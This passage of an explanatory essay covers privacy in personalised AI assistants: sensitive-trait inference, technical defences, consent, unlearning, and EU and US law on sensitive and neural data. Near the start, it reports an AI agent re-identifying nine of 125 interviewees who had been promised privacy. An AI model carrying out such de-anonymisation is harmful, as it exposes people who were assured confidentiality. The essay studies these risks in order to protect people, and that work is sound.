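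Anthropic had released partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists who had been promised privacy. Using the same method, the agent appears to have identified nine of them, though the researchers had to check the matches by hand. Once someone links Ruth's records to her name, every trait inferred from those records becomes a claim about her.

### Correct and false inferences

Correctly inferring a sensitive trait takes away a person's choice about who knows it. Kosinski and colleagues describe an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and send them offers. Vouchers for maternity clothes could reveal an unmarried woman's pregnancy to a family that might harm her for it, and cancelling the vouchers wouldn't undo the disclosure.

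If the prediction is false, the same vouchers could endanger a woman who isn't pregnant. Many false inferences do less harm but are hard to correct. An assistant that wrongly infers that Ruth has money troubles may show her only the cheapest hotels. She may never find out why, and correcting the inference might mean disclosing her income.

A more accurate detector falsely flags fewer people but correctly exposes more. If the sensitivity and specificity in the earlier example rose from 90% to 99%, the number of people falsely flagged would fall from 95 to about 10, but the number correctly exposed would rise from 45 to about 50. These harms can also fall on different groups. In Zaman and Garimella's experiment, men who asked about software matched the model's assumptions and were easy to identify, while women who asked similar questions were often mislabelled. People who are mislabelled need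 a way to correct the record, but a correction tool doesn't help someone whose trait the system has inferred correctly.

### What technical defences protect

No single defence protects every kind of information from everyone who might want it.

| Defence | What it protects, and from whom | Cost in personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Raw records, from the company and anyone who breaks into its servers | The model must fit on the device |
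| Storing preferences instead of logs | Exact messages, places and times, from anyone who obtains the profile | Less evidence for checking or revising a preference |
| Blocking categories of inference | Explicit statements of a trait, from readers of the profile or the assistant's messages | Small, unless the block extends to proxies |
| Adversarial removal | The trait, from anyone who analyses the data the model uses | Worse predictions of any preference that depends on the trait |
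| Differential privacy | One person's contribution, from anyone who sees the results | Random errors, which matter most for rare tastes |

A model that processes records on the user's own device can still infer sensitive traits. The models in LogToPersona, the test on invented phone logs, would infer a user's health habits and marital status on the phone, where anyone with access to it unlocked might find them. Using a smaller model may reduce quality only modestly. One of the smallest that Alajrami and colleagues tested scored 75.1 out of 100, compared with 77.3 for the best. But a local assistant still has to go online, and *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) shows that the websites a locally run agent visits can disclose its user's traits, especially demographic ones, to somebody monitoring the connection.

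**Storing preferences instead of logs** removes details that could identify someone. A note that Ruth likes quiet restaurants contains no trail of places and times to match against another database. But the preferences can themselves disclose a trait, as the lunch example shows. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders can infer stored preferences from an assistant's choices without seeing the profile, and that stronger protection made the assistant less useful. Discarding the logs can also make answers worse, as in the LUNAR tests, and if the system inferred a preference wrongly, it can't recheck the evidence.

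**Blocking categories of inference** means forbidding the system to record or mention traits such as religion. The General User Model's privacy audit is a more flexible version. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-6.1 Sol not to overshare sensitive information, it stopped naming traits altogether, but another model could still infer them in 21.0% of cases. Removing the traits' names from the stored records as well lowered this only to 20.6%.

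With the instruction, the assistant met all the user's stated requirements 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% before. However, this measure didn't count helpful extras, such as a fridge the user hadn't asked for, so it may miss much of the loss of personalisation. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medication. They also suggest showing it only the memories needed for a task, and getting the user's approval before it sends a message that might disclose a trait. They haven't yet tested these measures.

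**Adversarial removal** trains two models against each other. A preference model turns a person's records into a set of numbers, and a detector tries to infer a sensitive trait from those numbers. Training rewards the preference model for predicting choices well and penalises it when the detector succeeds. To train the detector, developers need to know the trait for at least some people, so they have to collect the information they want to hide. A stronger detector might still find the trait later.

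Removing all information about a sensitive trait from a model's predictions can make them less accurate. Suppose 90% of the 50 observant Muslim users want halal meals, and 2% of the other 950 do. If the predictions are to carry no information about religion, the model must recommend halal meals equally often in both groups. At a rate of 2%, it would recommend them to only one of the 50, so at least 44 of the 45 who want them would get the wrong lunch. Developers can choose partial removal instead, which gives more people the right lunch but discloses more about their religion.

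**Differential privacy** limits how much one person's data can affect a result. If two datasets differ only in one person's records, the probability of any given result can change by a factor of at most e^ε between them, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers achieve this by adding random noise. When ε is 1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people to a count. This hardly matters for a preference shared by 5,000 users but can hide one shared by three. A population model trained this way would protect Ruth's contribution from other users, but it would learn little about unusual tastes like hers.

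It also wouldn't stop the model from learning general patterns and applying them to her. If the pooled data show that people who avoid pork and alcohol and keep Friday lunchtimes free are usually Muslim, the model can draw that conclusion about somebody whose records it never used.

Ruth's phone could hide her preference from the assistant's maker by adding noise to it before sending it. With ε at 1 and a yes-or-no preference, the phone would send the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Someone who thought there was a 5% probability that she had some trait could raise that estimate to at most 12.5% after seeing that one answer. But an assistant that relied on the answer would order the wrong lunch for 27% of its users. If the phone sent the answer repeatedly with fresh noise, the assistant could average out the errors, but so could anyone else who saw the answers.

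## What consent can and cannot cover

Whether a company may collect a person's records often depends on consent. Suppose Ruth agrees to share a year of phone and heart-rate data with the maker of her assistant, so that it can learn when to interrupt her. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), her consent counts only if she gives it freely, for a specific purpose, with enough information and by a clear act, and she can withdraw it at any time. That standard is reasonable for the use she has in mind, a phone that rings when she would want it to. It works less well for uses and people she wasn't thinking about when she agreed.

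### Inferences and models that come later

The consent form lists call times, app use and heart rate, but it can't list everything that can be inferred from them. Twenty kinds of data make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and in the lunch example three ordinary preferences were enough to reveal a religion. Over the year, Ruth's record might show a pregnancy, a drinking problem or an illness that she hasn't discovered. Nobody can inform her about an inference that nobody has thought of. A stated purpose broad enough to include it, such as "understanding you better", gives her little idea of what she is agreeing to.

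The same records can also reveal more as models improve. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 law on brain data, raised this with KFF Health News in 2025, asking what someone might be able to read from today's data in five years. Leiva and colleagues warn that widespread sensing of brain and body could lead to systems much more accurate than today's sensors would suggest.

The GDPR's rule on purposes helps only partly. A company that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one, so the assistant's maker couldn't pass Ruth's pulse readings to a lender. But suppose next year's model detects signs of depression in her old logs and uses them to decide which calls to hold. The purpose is the same, although the company now knows something about Ruth that she never expected to share. Deleting the raw logs after 90 days would limit this problem, but it would also remove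 older records that may become useful again.

### Other people in the record

Ruth's call log also records when her brother rings and how long he talks, and it indirectly reveals that their father is ill. Neither man has agreed to share anything. The GDPR exempts Ruth's own household use of this information, but it still applies to the company that processes it for her.

A person can't keep their calls out of a company's data by refusing to share their own call log, because the people they talk to may share theirs. Suppose that one person in ten shares a call log and that people decide independently. If someone regularly talks to 10 people, the chance that at least one of them shares is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 50 people it is over 99%. A company could combine several of these logs to build a profile of somebody who has never used its products.

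Asking everyone in the log for consent would mean contacting perhaps hundreds of people and telling each one that Ruth's assistant analyses their calls. Limiting how the log is used is more workable. The assistant could use the brother's past calls to decide what to do with his next one, and the company could promise not to profile him or combine Ruth's log with other customers' logs. Ruth can't waive that limit for him, so the company would need a duty to respect it.

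### Withdrawal after training

If Ruth changes her mind in November, how much she can take back depends on where her data have gone.

| Where the data are | What removing them takes |
|---|---|
| Raw logs | Deleting the files and any backups |
| Notes such as "takes late calls from her brother" | Deleting the notes, including copies passed to other apps |
| Her weights in a pooled reward model | Deleting a few numbers |
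| The part of the model that everyone shares | Retraining it, or an approximation |
| Messages the assistant has already sent | Nobody can recall them |

The surest way to remove a person's influence from a trained model is to retrain it without their data, but this takes a lot of computing. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into portions, training a model on each and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal portions, deleting Ruth's data means retraining one model, which is 5% of the work. This saves less work when many people withdraw. If 20 people withdraw and their data lie in random portions, the company has to retrain about 1 − (19/20)²⁰ of the models, or 64%.

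Other methods of *unlearning* adjust the finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. They take less computation but are harder to check. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues recovered much of what had supposedly been removed from language models just by storing the models' numbers at lower precision. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, accordingly calls the right to object largely theoretical once data are part of a trained model. Under the GDPR, any processing that took place before a person withdrew consent also remains lawful.

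Even perfect unlearning might give Ruth less than she expects because, as with differential privacy, the model could still apply patterns from other people's data to her. It would mainly help by removing any distinctive message that the model had memorised and could repeat. For the most part, she gains more when a company deletes her logs, the notes about her and her personal weights, which it can do cheaply if it has kept track of them.

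### When refusing has a price

Consent also depends on a person being able to refuse without being worse off. Suppose a health insurer has three equal groups of customers, who know that their yearly claims will average $400, $800 and $1,200. Without heart-rate data, the insurer charges everyone $800. It then offers to charge anyone who shares their data according to their own risk. The healthiest group shares and pays $400. The remaining two groups' claims average $1,000, so the insurer would have to charge them that much, and the middle group shares too, to keep paying $800. The insurer can infer that anyone who still refuses is probably in the last group, and charge them $1,200.

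Each customer who shared made a free and sensible choice, but together those choices left everyone else unable to keep their health private at the old price. Even a healthy person who refuses on principle pays $1,200. Real markets are less simple because people don't know their own risks exactly and some countries restrict such pricing. Still, the example shows why better consent forms can't solve this problem.

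Employers have more direct power, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. Employees who were pressured into consenting also need to see their data to challenge how their employer uses it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how Uber drivers used their GDPR right of access to obtain records of how the company's systems treated them. A Dutch appeal court upheld their right to those records in 2023. A study for the European Trade Union Institute concludes that reforms now under discussion would let employers resist such requests if a worker wanted the data as evidence in a dispute.

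Default settings apply weaker pressure to far more people. If automatic enrolment can more than double the share of staff who save for retirement, a default that shares data like Ruth's will include many people who never chose to share it. EU law therefore doesn't accept a box ticked in advance as consent. It has done less about repeated requests. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted to let people accept or refuse online tracking once, for example in their browser. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the member states rejected this in October 2026 and would instead make websites wait four months before asking again.

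### Whether a flow fits its setting

The General User Model's privacy audit is based on *contextual integrity*, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Sending Ruth's pulse readings to her doctor in confidence fits the norms of medicine, but sending the same readings to her head teacher breaks those norms because the recipient and the terms have changed.

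Consent is only one of the terms on which information can be shared. A doctor can pass a test result to a specialist without a fresh signature, and a friend can break a confidence without having signed anything. The theory therefore also helps with Ruth's brother, who never consented but can reasonably expect his calls to go no further than her phone. Under the theory, an inference is also a new kind of information, so sending an assistant "heart rate 88" is a different flow from sending it "probably pregnant", even if the second comes entirely from readings like the first.

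Assistants are too new to have settled norms. People in the PRISM-X experiment expressed discomfort with passive personalisation, which is some evidence of a norm, but attitudes may change as people get used to it. Established norms can also be bad, such as a family's expectation that a husband may read his wife's messages. Nissenbaum therefore adds a second test, based on whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting and how it affects people's interests and freedom. These are better questions than whether someone signed a consent form, but reasonable people can disagree about the answers, so the theory doesn't always settle whether a flow is acceptable.

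### Broad, staged and dynamic consent

Medical researchers, who often store samples for studies not yet designed, have tried several ways to keep consent meaningful over time. *Broad consent* is a single agreement to a range of future uses, usually with an ethics committee reviewing each one. *Staged consent* divides the decision into steps, so that a person decides about some data only after learning what the data contain, as in the BITE browser extension. *Dynamic consent* lets people keep track of new uses and change their permissions over time, for example through a website.

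| Problem | Broad | Staged | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen inferences | Leaves them to a committee, if there is one | Shows the person the data first, but not every inference | Can ask when someone proposes a new inference |
| Other people | No help | No help, though the person may notice whom the data include | No help |
| Later models | Usually permits them | Needs another stage | Can ask again |
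| Withdrawal | Possible, but easy to forget | Easier before each stage than after | Easy to request, no easier to carry out |
| Pressure | Applies once | Applies at each stage | Can apply at any time |

Dynamic consent looks best in theory but takes the most effort. If a company updated its model monthly and asked Ruth separately about each combination of five kinds of data and three purposes, she would get 180 requests a year and soon stop reading them. A sensible compromise would be for an assistant to get broad consent for low-risk uses, such as learning how long she likes its answers to be, and ask again before it draws conclusions about health or sends anything to a new recipient. No form of consent solves the problems of other people and outside pressure, so the law has to set the limits there.

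### European law on sensitive inferences

The GDPR prohibits processing *special-category data*, which include data on health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. For a preference model, the important question is whether the prohibition covers only plain statements of such traits or also records from which someone could infer them.

*OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. The names aren't sensitive in themselves, but readers could use them to work out somebody's sexual orientation. The GDPR refers to data "revealing" religion or politics but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and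 "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction because it would weaken the protection, and ruled that publishing data from which readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) went further. It concerned a pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and held that a customer's name, address and order are health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer, and even if it is for someone else. By this reasoning, Ruth's nightly calls to a hospital ward may be health data about her father. Her explicit consent can lift the prohibition for her own data, but she can't consent for him.

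Neither ruling sets a minimum probability. Almost any long personal record gives some evidence about health, so a literal reading would make nearly all such records special-category data. Courts have so far dealt with clearer cases. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* describes a 2025 decision in which a Norwegian appeal court confirmed that the mere fact that someone uses the gay dating app Grindr is special-category data. Ordinary inferences, such as that Ruth likes quiet restaurants, are still personal data under the GDPR but have weaker protection.

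The EU's AI Act bans some inferences even when the person consents. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Ruth's school therefore couldn't use AI to read her stress from her watch during lessons even if she agreed, though her own assistant could do so at home. The Act also prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, politics, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, but that list doesn't include health. The emotion ban doesn't cover inferences from the wording of Ruth's messages, because wording isn't biometric data. It also may not cover a preference such as wanting to go home early, which isn't clearly an emotion.

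Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. They add bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they also postpone the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. High-risk systems include many of the emotion-recognition systems that the Act doesn't ban.

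### The proposed changes to the GDPR

Proposed changes to the GDPR would affect Ruth's data more, but they aren't law. The European Commission published them in November 2025. The member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, and Rudl reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February.

One change would allow sensitive data to remain in AI datasets and models if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a negotiating note from April, would limit this exception to "incidental and residual" data that the developer never intended to process. The exception therefore wouldn't cover a company that set out to infer Ruth's health, though it might cover one that trained a model on her messages and incidentally took in her father's diagnosis.

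Another change concerns *legitimate interests*, a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if the person's interests and rights don't outweigh the company's interests. The April note would have dropped a special provision applying this ground to AI, partly because regulators already accept that application and partly because an unconditional right to object would be technically hard to honour. But the position agreed in October includes such a provision. noyb's *AI* (2026), an article by a privacy campaign group, argues that the provision would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including the use of old chats and data on people who were never customers.

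"Automatically" may be too strong, since Rudl reports that the ordinary rules on legitimate interests, including a right to object, would still apply. But in practice the change would shift the effort from the company to the individual. Ruth would have to find out that a company was using her data and then object, preferably before training began. Her brother might never learn there was anything to object to.

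### Laws on brain data

American laws on brain data mostly protect data from particular kinds of measurement. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws by July 2026, in Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont, with a bill in Delaware awaiting the governor's signature. Connecticut's definition covers information generated by measuring the central nervous system, according to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025). That includes readings from an EEG headset but not from a wristband that detects nerve signals on their way to the hand. Montana's definition also covers the peripheral nerves but, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), excludes information derived from the downstream physical effects of nerve activity.

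Ruth's pulse is one of those downstream effects. If an EEG headset and a watch both suggest that she is anxious, these laws give special protection to the headset's readings but not the watch's, although the conclusion could harm her equally either way. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data, not to regulate the algorithms that use them. California's general privacy law is broader because it counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them to profile someone's preferences, whatever data the inferences come from.

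Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" and a right to change one's mind about using neurotechnology. It doesn't define either kind of privacy, and an advisory council has until January 2027 to propose definitions. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) finds no federal statute specifically on neural data, and the federal health-privacy law HIPAA doesn't cover most consumer devices. The MIND Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would mainly order the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject, including the heart rate and eye movement data that companies use to infer mental states.

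Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator, then bought an EEG headset from Emotiv, which stored his recordings on its servers and kept them for research. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. Emotiv argued that the data were anonymous, but the court held that research use needed specific consent and agreeing to the headset's general terms wasn't enough.

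| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach inferences? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR on special-category data | In force, with changes under negotiation | Yes, even uncertain ones |
| AI Act on emotions | In force | Yes, but only from biometric data, at work or in education |
| AI Act on biometric categorisation | In force | Yes, for listed traits only |
| Neural-data laws in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut | In force | Mainly recordings, though California's general law covers inferred preferences |
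| Vermont's neurological rights | In force | Unclear without definitions |
| US MIND Act | Not passed | It would order a study of them |
| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, adopted in 2025 | Not binding on states | Yes, including mental states inferred from other bodily data |
| Chile's constitution and the Emotiv ruling | In force | The constitution covers information from brain activity; the ruling concerned recordings |

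### A right to mental privacy

Some ethicists and lawyers want stronger protection than consent can give. Ienca and Andorno proposed a human right to mental privacy in 2017. On this view, people need to be able to consider leaving a job, a partner or a religion, and perhaps drop the idea, before anybody else knows. A decoder that detected the thought would take away that chance. The insurance example adds an argument from fairness, because if one person's consent makes another person's refusal expensive, only a rule that binds everyone protects the person who refuses. The AI Act's ban on reading emotions at work follows this logic. It applies even if an employee agrees, so employers have no reason to press for consent.

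A right to mental privacy needs a boundary. Cooley's *Wave of State Legislation Targets Mental Privacy and Neural Data* (2025) describes mental privacy as covering inferences about emotions, attention and preferences. If the right covered such inferences from any source, it would restrict a film service that guesses someone likes thrillers. Limiting it to brain recordings would leave out phone logs, which for now probably reveal much more. It seems better to base bans on who receives an inference and what they can do with it. An employer who learns that Ruth is exhausted can pass her over for promotion, while an assistant that works only for her can use the same inference to hold her calls.

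Strict rules can also deny help to people who want it. Ruth may be glad of a watch that detects when she is overwhelmed, and a law that forbade the inference for her own good would override a choice that mainly affects her. This objection is strongest for people who can't easily state their wishes. For example, a woman with advanced dementia who no longer speaks might have a pulse that rises before evening baths but not before morning ones. She can't give informed consent to the sensor, but without it her carers may never find out that evenings are the problem.

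Disability law already expects carers to attempt this kind of inference. In 2014 the UN committee on disability rights said that when nobody can establish what a person wants, decisions should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than other people's view of the person's best interests. A rule that made explicit personal consent the only lawful basis for such inference would exclude people who cannot give it from help that a more articulate resident could request. A relative or guardian can sometimes consent for them, but may have interests of their own, such as lower fees or a quieter patient.

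Her situation also makes errors more dangerous, because she can't correct them. A raised pulse might mean fear, or only that the evening carer makes her laugh. The carers could treat the reading as a reason to test a change, such as moving the bath to the morning for two weeks and watching whether she resists less. Someone independent of the care home should review the result, and the home shouldn't use the readings for anything else, such as deciding how much sedation she gets.
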